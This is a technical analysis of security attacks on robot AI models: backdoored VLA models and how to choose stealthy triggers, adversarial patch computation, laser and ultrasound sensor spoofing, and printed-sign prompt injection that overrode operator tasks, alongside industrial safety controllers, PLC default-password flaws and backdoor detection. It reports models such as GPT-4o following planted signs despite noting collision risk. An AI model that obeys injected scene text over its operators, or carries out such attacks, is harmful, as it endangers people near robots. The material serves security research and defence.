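An attacker doesn't have to place a trigger that is already common in buildings, such as VicOne's yellow floor marker, but a common trigger could also expose the backdoor by activating it during the operator's acceptance tests or a staged rollout. Suppose the operator makes 50 independent test runs, and the robot has a probability g of passing the trigger in each one. If the backdoor activates 83.5% of the time when the robot passes the trigger, which is DGBA's success rate, the chance of at least one activation is 1 − (1 − 0.835g)⁵⁰. This is about 99% if g is 10%, and about 4% if g is 0.1%.

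A common trigger could still escape tests at the maker's site if that site has no such markers. The backdoor would then probably activate soon after delivery, while the customer was watching the new robots closely.

Objects that resemble the trigger can also expose the backdoor by setting it off. Wenger and colleagues tried 26 everyday accessories, such as hats, scarves and masks, on models whose trigger was a bandana. More than half activated the backdoor over 50% of the time. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), lookalikes of a fake-beard trigger had a false-positive rate of 50.8%. Both studies used image classifiers, but a warehouse has plenty of tape, labels and signs that could resemble a floor-patch trigger.

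The attacker can train the model to ignore objects that resemble the trigger. In *BEAT*, one model's backdoor activated in 81.3% of scenes without the trigger. Further training on pairs of images that differed only in the trigger reduced this to zero. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photos of other bandanas, which greatly reduced false activations but didn't eliminate them. Both methods require more influence over training, and the attacker has to guess which similar objects the robot will encounter.

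A rare trigger avoids most of these problems and lets the attacker choose when the backdoor activates. DGBA's computer-generated patch is a rare trigger, so its 83.5% result doesn't show that an ordinary yellow marker would work as well. But someone has to put the patch in the right place on the robot's route, and staff must not remove it. Warehouses accept goods from strangers all day, so a trigger printed on a parcel might get inside without an accomplice. The sender would have little control, though, over when a robot passed it or from which side.

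An unusual arrangement of ordinary objects could be a compromise. People and umbrellas are common, but the backdoor in *CIS-BA* activates only when one is above the other. In a warehouse, an attacker might use the relative position of two crates, which would look innocent and could be rare enough to miss in testing. None of the experiments on moving robots tested such a trigger.

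## Can an attacker mislead a robot whose model is clean?

An attacker can make some robots misbehave without touching their model, software or network. One kind of attack corrupts what a sensor records, for instance with a laser aimed at the camera. The other uses real text or objects, like the taped-up sheet that tells a robot to turn left, which the robot reads correctly but shouldn't obey. Liu and colleagues point out that a filter for malicious text can't solve this second problem, because even a harmless sentence becomes an attack if the robot lets it override the assigned task.

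### How does an attacker compute a patch?

An adversarial patch belongs to the first kind. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, write a camera image with a patch in it as

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + P ⊙ M

I is the original image, P is the patch, and M is a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the scene and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker looks for the P that minimizes the average of L(f(I′, T)) over many images and instructions T, where f is the model and L is a loss that falls as the attack gets more effective.

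The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch's pixels change. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts the patch slightly and repeats this hundreds of times. The calculation requires the weights of the victim's model or a similar one, and anyone can download those weights if the model is open.

Taowen Wang and colleagues presented the first patch attacks on VLAs at ICCV 2025. They used three objectives. One makes the robot's actions differ as much as possible from the correct ones, another focuses on the robot's position, and the third steers it towards an action the attacker chose. When Li and colleagues repeated these attacks for their AttackVLA benchmark, OpenVLA failed 94% to 100% of its LIBERO tasks, depending on the objective, and SpatialVLA failed 39% to 55%.

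Only the third objective works with π0-fast, and the model failed 24.8% of its tasks under that attack. Some of those failures would have happened anyway. Lu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their own copy of π0-fast for *Phantom Menace*, a study of attacks on robot sensors, and it failed 14.5% of tasks in the same four suites without an attack.

The physical result has the same weakness. Li and colleagues put the printed patch in front of a Franka arm, which failed its task in 42.5% of 200 trials. On the same arm, the model with their backdoor failed 40% of its runs when no trigger was present. The patch may therefore have added very little to the failure rate, although one trial ended with the arm crashing into a bin.

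### Patches that work on other models

Wang and colleagues' patches often fail on models other than the one the attacker used to compute them, because they exploit how that model encodes its actions and other VLAs encode theirs differently. Fu and colleagues noticed, however, that such patches tend to end up looking like the joints of a robot arm. Their explanation is that a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement towards an object, so a patch that resembles an arm gives it the wrong starting point.

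VLA-Hijack exploits this with a patch that covers 5% of the image. One part of the loss used to compute the patch suppresses the model's internal features of the real arm, and the other gives the patch the features of an arm. Fu and colleagues computed the patch on an OpenVLA model trained for LIBERO's Spatial suite and tried it on eleven other models.

| Models under attack | Failures, no patch | Failures, best earlier patch | Failures, VLA-Hijack |
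|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three other versions | 28.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA, four versions | 5.1% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 8.3% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

The average over all eleven is 61.6%, but of the two unfamiliar designs, the patch transfers well to UniVLA and poorly to CronusVLA. All these tests took place in simulation. The method also depends on the robot seeing its own arm, but the camera on an AMR usually faces away from the machine. If the AMR has no arm, there is nothing obvious for the patch to imitate.

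Liu and colleagues report in their survey that another transferable patch, UPA-RFAS, was tested both in simulation and on a real robot. They warn that a physical patch on a moving robot faces much the same obstacles as a backdoor trigger, plus the camera's automatic exposure.

FreezeVLA is designed to make the robot stop responding. It searches for instructions that are likely to make the robot move, then alters the camera image until the robot stays still even when given them. In the AttackVLA tests, this held the arm still in 95.4% of runs with OpenVLA, 73.3% with SpatialVLA and 59.8% with π0-fast. The attack makes small changes to pixels throughout the image, so a sheet of paper on a wall wouldn't be enough, and the attacker would need some way to alter the video before it reaches the model. Li and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation.

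Retraining is the main defence researchers have tried against patches. One method in Liu and colleagues' survey, VLAGuard, fine-tunes the model so that a patch is less able to draw the model's attention away from the task. Its developers tested it in simulation and in 2,000 real-world trials.

### Lasers, radio interference and ultrasound

An attacker who uses physical signals doesn't need a copy of the model. Lu and colleagues tested six such attacks on cameras and two on microphones. They had a Franka arm with two cameras and a microphone pick up a block and put it down. The table shows how many of ten runs each model completed.

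| Attack | How it works | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | A laser saturates the image sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | A projector adds a false image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser stripes | A flickering laser colours some rows of the image | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Radio stripes | Interference corrupts rows on their way to the computer | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
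| Radio truncation | Interference joins parts of different frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | Sound disturbs the motion sensor for image stabilisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Microphone noise | Ultrasound drowns out the spoken instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False voice | Laser or ultrasound adds an instruction not to move | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically. Ten runs are too few to rank the attacks, but most of the camera attacks made the robot fail its task almost every time.

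Lu and colleagues consider these results closely aligned with their simulations, but the simulations made π0 and π0-fast look much safer than they were on the real arm. In simulation, strong light projection lowered π0's success rate by no more than about eight percentage points in any suite, but on the real arm π0 completed only one run in ten. Radio truncation left π0-fast with a success rate of 93% or more in two simulated suites, even at full strength, but stopped it completely on the real arm.

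Lu and colleagues also tried a defence called adversarial training, in which 30% of the training data contained simulated camera attacks. It helped OpenVLA most against ultrasound blur, raising the model's success rate in the Object suite from zero to 66.6% at medium blur strength. Against truncation in the same suite, the rate rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%. The training lowered OpenVLA's normal success rate by about three percentage points. They tested the defence only in simulation and against the same six kinds of attack that the training data contained, so it is unknown how well it works against other kinds.

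The false voice is a borderline case because the laser or ultrasound corrupts the microphone's signal, but the robot interprets the added words correctly. OpenVLA-OFT obeyed the voice most consistently, probably because its designers had added a component that makes it follow instructions more closely. π0 and π0-fast mostly ignored it. Lu and colleagues suspect that these two models had memorised what to do in each scene, which protects them from this attack but is undesirable in a robot meant to follow instructions.

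### Moving a robot on its own map

Most AMRs depend on LiDAR more than these arms do. A LiDAR calculates distance as d = ct/2, where t is the time a laser pulse takes to return and c is the speed of light. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to overwrite real measurements. A false return that arrives 10 nanoseconds earlier than the real one makes a wall appear 1.5 metres closer.

Localisation software looks for the shift that makes each set of readings line up with the map or with earlier readings. If enough of the readings are false, the best match is in the wrong place.

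*SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested this on real ground vehicles. Some surroundings give the software fewer features to match, so the paper introduced a score that predicts where an attack would do the most damage. The attacks caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three common localisation algorithms. The work targeted self-driving cars, and 4.2 metres is wider than a typical lane. In a warehouse, an error of that size could put a robot in the wrong aisle on its own map.

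*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) is closer to AMRs because it targeted a VLP-16 LiDAR with a motion sensor, in a setup like a mobile robot's. The attacker used a pulsed laser with a focusing lens, plus a camera that found the LiDAR and a motorised turntable that kept the laser pointed at it, so the laser can follow a moving robot. The attack succeeded in nearly 100% of trials against three SLAM algorithms (KISS-ICP, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM), even in surroundings with many features and wherever the laser was placed.

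The researchers recorded sensor data during the attack and compared the resulting paths with those from attack-free data. No robot steered by the false position, so the experiment doesn't show what an AMR would have hit. A robot could also compare its LiDAR position with the rotation of its wheels. If the LiDAR position has moved five metres but the wheels have rolled only one, the two can't both be right. A slow drift would be harder to catch this way. A robot that is lost on its map may still stop for a real obstacle if it has an independent scanner.

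Robots that use printed codes on floors or shelves to navigate could be misled more simply, by swapping two of the codes. The camera would read both correctly, and a filter that looks for instructions would not flag them because location codes contain no instructions.

### Printed instructions

In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked vehicles that use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. The attacker can't see the model's weights but can send it test images, and knows the vehicle's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model. The attacker adds only a sign to the scene.

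The researchers chose both the words and the appearance of the sign by search. They scored each candidate by the share of images for which the model gave the attacker's desired answer. Searching over several images at once matters because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see. Signs optimised for single views of a drone's landing site succeeded on 84% of those views but only 48% of new ones. Signs optimised for a whole set of views succeeded on 73% of that set and 71% of new views.

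A sign's wording affected the attack's success more than its appearance did. When GPT-4o chose where the drone should land, signs with poor wording and optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for good wording in plain colours and 72.8% when both were optimised. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on a driving model, so an attacker could choose a language that people nearby don't read.

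The real-world test used a small robotic car with a second vehicle in front of it, so the model should have stopped the car. The printed sign was either on the second vehicle or to one side.

| Model | Chose to proceed, no sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's written reasoning included a warning that the car might collide if it moved forward, but its final output was still to proceed, with the sign given as the reason. This is close to the behaviour in VicOne's floor-marker scenario, and a sheet of paper was enough to produce it in a clean model.

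The percentages count the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. In the comparison without an attack, Burbano and colleagues removed the object that carried the sign, so they didn't measure the effect of a sign with neutral words. A separate test in a flight simulator followed a drone's whole movement. The drone always landed on the clear roof without the attack, but chose the roof with debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign declaring it safe. Burbano and colleagues proposed filters and further training as defences but didn't test any.

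### Which notes does a model obey?

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace with baskets, toy food and a printed note. They asked three models to plan where a piece of fruit should go, but no robot carried out the plans. In 5,670 trials, they tried 20 malicious notes and a neutral control that wished the reader a nice day. They also tested defences.

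The malicious notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The neutral note never changed the result. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written to carry the authority of an operator, a system update or a safety rule had success rates between 57% and 80% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Gemini and GPT-4o were easier to mislead when the operator gave a more explicit rule. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule never worked if the operator had only named the right basket, but they succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o if the operator had spelled out the rule for every category. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite.

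They split each model's overall rate into two parts:

P(success) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note 35.1% of the time and complied in 76.7% of those cases, so it did both about 27% of the time. Gemini mentioned the note more often (52.1%) but complied less often when it did (56.4%). Qwen had lower rates of both, at 24.2% and 20.7%. The model's written explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so checking these explanations might catch many attacks on planners that produce them. This check wouldn't work on a VLA that outputs only movements, because it produces no explanation.

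The three defences left these success rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A second, separate check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Masking seems the obvious choice unless the robot has to read text such as shelf labels. Samarakoon and colleagues name warehouse shelves as a case where their defences could interfere with the work. An AMR that ignores all signs might also drive into an aisle that staff have closed. Conversely, Liu and colleagues list an attack that makes a robot stop unnecessarily by abusing its safety rules. The researchers also wrote the notes in these tests by hand, in plain wording. An attacker who optimised the wording against a defended model, as in CHAI, might do better.

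### Two demonstrations on robot dogs

These models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones can also follow instructions from their surroundings. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 behave aggressively through its camera and microphone. The robot used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, Google models for controlling robots. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one test used phrases spoken near the robot, and another used a QR code with an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. BT6 also describes cases in which the robot ignored or delayed its operator's commands because of something it had seen or heard earlier.

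Antipov reports a clear change in behaviour after the robot read the code but does not say how many trials were run, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. BT6 also found a firmware command that switches off the robot's obstacle avoidance. A model with access to that command can remove a safeguard as well as choose a bad movement, which is a reason to deny the model access to such commands.

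The team also reported that an attacker could forge messages during the Go2's wireless update process. This might provide part of the delivery route that CVE-2026-1442 lacked, although Antipov doesn't report that BT6 installed a forged package this way.

In June 2026, iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* described VicOne's demonstration of a robot dog that the company had trained with a VLA. The dog made a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and took a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When a researcher held a flyer with bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch.

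This is weaker evidence than the Black Hat test, because VicOne trained the model it attacked. The flyer also covered part of the picture that should have produced the heart. iThome reports no trial with a harmless flyer, which would have shown whether the words changed the result.

### What does a backdoor add?

In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues tested patches and backdoors on the same models, so the two can be compared directly. The simulation results are averages over the four LIBERO suites. DropVLA appears in AttackVLA under its earlier name, TabVLA.

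| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast | π0-fast on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted patch | Task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| FreezeVLA | Arm stays still | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% | – |
| BadVLA, with a red mug | Task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% | – |
| DropVLA, visual trigger | Static state | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA | Attacker's whole sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 50.0% |

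In simulation, backdoors are more reliable on the models that resist patches. This advantage is less certain on real hardware, where DropVLA did worse than the patch by its own measure. BackdoorVLA is the only attack in the table that makes the robot complete a long task of the attacker's choosing. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit this purpose better because training can teach the model a new movement.

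A printed instruction can also be precise, and it requires no training. The QR code at Black Hat specified a target and an action. But such an instruction works only if the robot reads text and lets it influence decisions, and it can trigger only actions the robot can already perform. A backdoor can work in a model that reads no text, and masking the text in an image would not stop the model from responding to a trigger such as a mug or a floor marker.

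| | Access before the attack | Access during the attack | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | A copy of the model or a similar one | A place in the camera's view | The pattern, also in any recorded video |
| Laser, radio or ultrasound | None to the robot or its model | Equipment within range of the sensor | No object, but possibly odd sensor data |
| Printed instruction | Test queries for an optimised sign, none for a simple one | A place in the camera's view | Readable text, until someone removes it |
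| Backdoor | Training data, a checkpoint or the installed model | A trigger, unless the building already has one | Altered weights in every copy |

If the attacker has removed the sign or laser after an accident, investigators who test the robot will find a model that works properly. They would need the recorded sensor data to learn what happened. A backdoor leaves evidence in the weights, and the same fault in many robots could lead investigators back to a supplier. But if the backdoor's trigger is an ordinary mug, it will look much less suspicious in a video than a sign with orders on it.

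Whether the supply chain is worth an attacker's trouble depends heavily on the trigger. Let C be the one-off cost of planting the backdoor, t the cost of getting a trigger into one building, and s the cost of a runtime attack in one building. Over n buildings, the backdoor is cheaper if C + nt < ns, or

n > C / (s − t), provided that t is less than s.

Placing a rare trigger takes about as much work (t) as placing a sign (s), so the attacker saves almost no work, however many buildings there are. If the trigger is already common, t is close to zero, but acceptance tests are more likely to reveal the attack.

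For an attacker targeting a single robot that obeys written text, putting up a sign is therefore easier than compromising the supply chain. Few AMRs in service seem to obey written text, and for those that navigate by LiDAR, the nearest equivalent is using a laser to make them misjudge their position on the map. Compromising the supply chain makes more sense for an attacker who wants a robot that can't read to make one particular movement, or who wants to affect many sites without sending anyone to them.

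## Would the collision-avoidance system stop a robot with a corrupted model?

In the scenario with the yellow floor marker, the robot drives on for three metres as a forklift crosses. According to VicOne, collision avoidance does not engage because the model indicates a clear path. But industrial AMRs usually have two systems that prevent collisions. The navigation software steers around obstacles, and a corrupted model could defeat it. A separate safety system cuts power to the motors when something comes too close, whatever path the navigation software has planned.

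### The scanner and the safety controller

The MiR250, a low AMR that carries up to 250 kilograms, is a useful example because its manuals describe the safety system in detail. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Specifications* (2025), it has two safety-rated scanners, at the front and rear, that together cover the full circle around the robot, 200 mm above the floor.

*The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), an article by the scanners' maker, SICK, explains how the scanners work. A rotating mirror sweeps a pulsed laser beam through one plane to measure the distance in each direction. The scanner stores the outlines of several protective fields, areas that must stay clear while the robot drives. By default, it signals a stop only after detecting an object in two successive rotations. Installers can raise this number so that dust or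 sparks don't halt the robot, but the robot then travels further before it reacts.

On the MiR250, the signal goes to a safety PLC, a small industrial computer separate from the one that runs the navigation software. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (2023), the robot then stops, the PLC cuts the motor power and spring-applied brakes engage. Any object wider than about 70 mm in the protective field triggers this stop. The robot starts moving again once the field has been clear for two seconds.

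A corrupted model can't shrink the field by giving a false speed, because the safety system selects the field based on the speed that the motor encoders measure. The faster the robot drives, the further ahead the field extends. Another function stops the robot if it exceeds 2.07 metres per second, or 1.3 with a shelf on top.

Two security advisories from the maker, Mobile Industrial Robots, support the claim that this system is separate. *PSA-003* and *PSA-006* describe how an attacker could use default passwords to take control of a robot through its web interface or programming interface. Both state that the safety PLC's emergency stop function still works. Such an attacker would have about as much control over the robot's route as a backdoored model does.

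### What does ISO 3691-4 require?

ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks, including AMRs. According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the brakes should work when the power supply fails and engage automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering. They should also be able to stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection. The load has to stay in place during an emergency stop.

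The standard also sets a minimum performance level for each safety function, as Process Online explains. Performance levels run from a to e and come from another standard, ISO 13849-1. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that would stop the function from working when someone needed it. According to SICK, a safety function with this type of laser scanner can reach level d at most. The MiR250's personnel detection has level d, and Omron lists the same level for its LD robots, with two redundant channels.

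The MiR250's personnel detection has a rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which gives about a 1.5% chance of a dangerous failure over the robot's design life of 20,000 hours. A fleet of 50 would have about 0.7 such failures on average over that time. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way and the navigation software doesn't avoid them either. A backdoored model may remove that second protection. The calculation covers component faults but not deliberate tampering.

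A robot's specifications aren't enough to show whether a whole installation meets ISO 3691-4. The MiR250's maker says it followed the principles of the standard but excludes several clauses, and the standard also has requirements for the company that operates the robots.

### Stopping from 1.3 metres per second

A robot's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

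s = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time of the scanner and controller, and a the deceleration. The published test results for a MiR250 without a shelf fit this formula well when t is about 0.3 seconds and a is about 1.2 m/s². At 1.3 metres per second, the formula gives 0.39 metres before braking and 0.70 metres while braking, for a total of 1.09 metres, compared with the 1.095 metres the maker measured.

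| Speed | Measured stopping distance | Length of protective field ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.285 m | 0.500 m |
| 0.9 m/s | 0.620 m | 0.835 m |
| 1.3 m/s | 1.095 m | 1.310 m |
| 1.7 m/s | 1.715 m | 1.930 m |
| 2.07 m/s | 2.410 m | 2.625 m |

At each of these speeds, the field is 215 mm longer than the stopping distance.

Suppose that VicOne's backdoor activates when the robot is two metres from the forklift's path, and that the forklift is already crossing. The robot drives on for about 0.7 metres at 1.3 metres per second before the scanner detects the forklift at the edge of the protective field. The robot then stops about 20 cm short of the forklift. The model may still be outputting a drive command, but the motors have no power. VicOne's scenario therefore fails on a robot with an intact safety system of this kind. VicOne's text doesn't mention a safety-rated scanner, but the company's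 later sponsored article in The Robot Report, *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), concedes that cybersecurity can't replace functional safety, the branch of engineering that produces such systems.

The 20 cm margin isn't guaranteed. The maker tested a new robot in a laboratory. According to the maker's guide, worn parts, the load and the floor affect the stopping distance, so installers have to do a brake test on site.

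The field also extends only about 15 cm beyond the robot's sides, so it gives little warning of someone who steps out from behind a rack. If a person appears 0.6 metres ahead, the robot in this example would be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it hit them. Operators can reduce this danger by marking such places on the map as speed zones, because a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second stops in 13.5 cm. But the navigation software applies the speed zones, and a corrupted model that controls the speed might ignore them. The backdoor could then make an accident more likely even though the safety system worked as designed.

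### Obstacles above and below the laser

The scanners cover a single plane. Two 3D cameras and eight proximity sensors detect obstacles at other heights, but they aren't safety-rated. If a corrupted model processes their data, nothing independent checks the result.

Mobile Industrial Robots' *General safety precautions* lists the forks of a forklift among the things the robot can't reliably detect. In VicOne's scenario, the scanner should detect the forklift's body, but the robot could still drive into forks that extend above or below the scanner's plane. The manufacturer gives the same warning about empty pallets, overhanging objects, and walls of glass or reflective material. The robot may also drive into a ladder with a person on it or over someone's feet, which the protective fields don't take into account.

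A corrupted model could drive the robot down a staircase or off a loading dock, because a scanner aimed straight ahead can't detect a missing floor. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2020) recommended marking staircases on the map as "Forbidden zones", which the navigation software avoids. The current precautions warn that these zones are not safety-rated and advise physical barriers such as bollards instead. Bollards would also protect a robot whose model has a backdoor, if the scanner can detect them.

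### Driving with the protective fields off

The MiR250's protective fields would normally stop it before it reached a charging station or shelf, so the robot mutes them (switches them off) when it docks at most types of marker. They stay off until the robot has undocked and started on a new route. Operators can also add muting to a job.

While the fields are off, the safety system limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second. A fully loaded MiR250 weighs 344 kilograms and has about 15 joules of kinetic energy at this speed, compared with about 290 at 1.3 metres per second. This makes a collision much less violent, but the robot doesn't stop for a person in its way and could trap them against a wall.

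The maker requires visible tape or similar marking around these areas, at least one metre from the hazard, and forbids workstations inside them. If the tape is yellow, a trigger like VicOne's would be most common where the scanner offers no protection. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot would take ten seconds to cover VicOne's three metres, so most people could step aside.

Muting also makes the safety system less independent, because the navigation system starts the docking action that causes the safety system to switch off the fields. If a builder let a learned planner choose such actions, a backdoored planner might mute the fields away from the dock, though the robot would still move at no more than 0.3 metres per second. A builder could prevent this by allowing muting only when a separate safety-rated device confirms that the robot is at a permitted fixed location.

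Other settings weaken the protection without switching it off. When the robot carries a shelf, the fields have blind spots around the shelf's legs, which would otherwise set off the scanner. The maker also offers reduced safety settings for tight spaces. With these, a MiR250 can make a right-angle turn in a corridor 1 metre wide instead of 1.5 metres.

### Loads and arms

A robot can hurt someone with its load even if its base never touches them. The MiR250 doesn't check the height of its load, so a tall load can hit a hanging fixture that the robot passes under. Driving over a sill or a gap can also make a load fall. The safety system limits how fast the robot turns on the spot, but the user guide warns that this limit doesn't ensure a stable load. A backdoor that made the robot take a bad route or turn sharply could therefore tip a load without exceeding the robot's limits.

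An arm on top of an AMR adds hazards that a scanner 20 cm above the floor can't detect. The arm can swing into someone standing outside the protective field, or drop a part, as the backdoored industrial arms in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. The MiR250 has connections that let its safety PLC also cut power to equipment on top. The company that fits the arm has to use these connections and calculate the reliability of the combined machine, because the performance levels in the user guide apply only to the configuration it describes.

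### Changing the safety controller

An attacker who can reprogram the safety PLC can remove the protection entirely. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* (2021), MiR robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords for the PLC, which someone on the robot's internal network could use to disable the emergency stop function. The advisory adds that another flaw could give an attacker access to this network through the robot's own Wi-Fi. It rates the password flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists all MiR robots as affected, while MITRE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) lists only the MiR100, with software up to version 2.8.1.1.

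GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) explains why staff might not notice an altered PLC program. The program could stop the PLC from reacting to objects close to the robot while the navigation software still received the laser data, so the robot would keep steering around obstacles and appear safe. If its model were also backdoored, the robot could behave normally until it met the trigger and then hit someone. An attacker could also alter the scanner's settings, for example to make a protective field too short.

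Since June 2020, each robot has come with a unique password printed on paper. Owners of older robots have to change the password themselves, so some robots may still have the default. The user guide gives a checksum (a short number calculated from the settings) for the standard safety configuration. A technician could compare it with the checksum on the robot, ideally using a tool that doesn't rely on the robot's own computer.

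This flaw makes VicOne's scenario possible on an AMR, but the attacker has to compromise both the model and the PLC, because a poisoned model in an update doesn't reprogram the PLC. An attacker who controlled the whole update might try to include code that did, but would then need the PLC's password or another flaw in it. An attacker could also attack the safety system directly by aiming a laser at the scanner, as in the LiDAR attacks on localisation, but this requires equipment on site.

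### A stopped fleet

An attacker may want robots to stop, even though stopping is the safe response for a single AMR. A backdoor could make robots halt in busy aisles or drive at racks until their scanners stop them. A MiR250 restarts by itself after an ordinary stop for an obstacle, but after some other stops, including one for excessive speed, a person has to press a button on the robot. If that takes one worker three minutes per robot, restarting 50 takes two and a half hours, and the robots will stop again if the trigger is still there.

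A robot that stops in a doorway can also block an escape route. With MiR's fleet software, an operator can send all robots out of marked evacuation zones in an emergency, but this works only if the robots' navigation software carries out the command. Staff can release the brakes with a switch and push a robot away, though this may be hard if the robot is fully loaded.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

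A wheeled AMR's safety system only has to stop the wheels, but cutting the power to a two-legged robot may make it fall on the person the safety system was supposed to protect. As a rough guide, the top of a rigid 1.7-metre pole that tips over hits the floor at about seven metres per second. A humanoid would probably fall differently because its joints would give way, but anyone closer to it than about its height would be in danger even if it had stopped walking.

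One alternative is to lower the robot before it loses power. Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid for work close to people in September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Kneeling is a controlled movement, so the motors and their control software have to keep working during the stop. An AMR's safety system can stop the wheels without the navigation computer. A humanoid needs an equally independent controller that can also keep it balanced as it kneels.

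No finished ISO standard covers such robots in industry. ISO 3691-4 excludes them, as BSI notes, and the existing standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of a robot moving around. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under consultation. A revised ISO 13482, which covers service robots outside industry, had reached the final draft stage.

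Work on the industrial standard began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it should be ready around July 2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months of October 2026. If both forecasts are right, the robots will arrive a few months before the standard. The committee also has difficult technical work to do. According to The Robot Report, a study group of more than 60 people called for measures of stability, test methods and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls.

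China is preparing its own standards. A draft plan sets a 2028 target of 100 or more important standards for humanoids, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry announced a consultation on several planned mandatory standards for humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so the requirements are still to come.

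### Which robots does the scenario fit?

VicOne's scenario applies to robots that rely on the corrupted model, or on other software the attacker controls, to detect obstacles. The TurtleBot3 in the floor-patch experiment was one such robot. The Unitree Go2 is plausibly another, because a firmware command can switch off its obstacle avoidance. The scenario would also apply to humanoids if their makers deployed them around people without an independent way to bring them safely to the ground.

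A corrupted model could cause a warehouse AMR like the MiR250 to collide with something only if the attacker also altered its safety controller, or if the trigger appeared where the protective fields are off or where the scanner can't detect the hazard. Otherwise, VicOne's yellow marker would probably leave the robot standing still in front of a forklift.

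## Can a backdoored model be detected before or while it runs?

An acceptance test on ordinary routes won't expose a backdoored model, because it was trained to behave normally whenever the trigger was absent. In LIBERO, an untampered OpenVLA completed 96.7% of its tasks on average, and *BadVLA*'s backdoored version completed 95.9%. A tester would need an untampered copy for comparison and about 8,700 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

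### Searching for the trigger by trial

A tester could instead try to set the backdoor off. Suppose the tester has a list of 1,000 objects that might be the trigger, and tries each one in nine positions, at three distances and under four kinds of lighting:

1,000 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 108,000 runs

At one minute per run, this takes 75 days of continuous testing. A model that fails 3.3% of its tasks without a trigger would fail about 3,600 of these runs anyway, and the tester would have to repeat each failed run to see whether the object had caused the failure. If the trigger is a pair of objects, the list contains 499,500 pairs and the same search takes more than a century.

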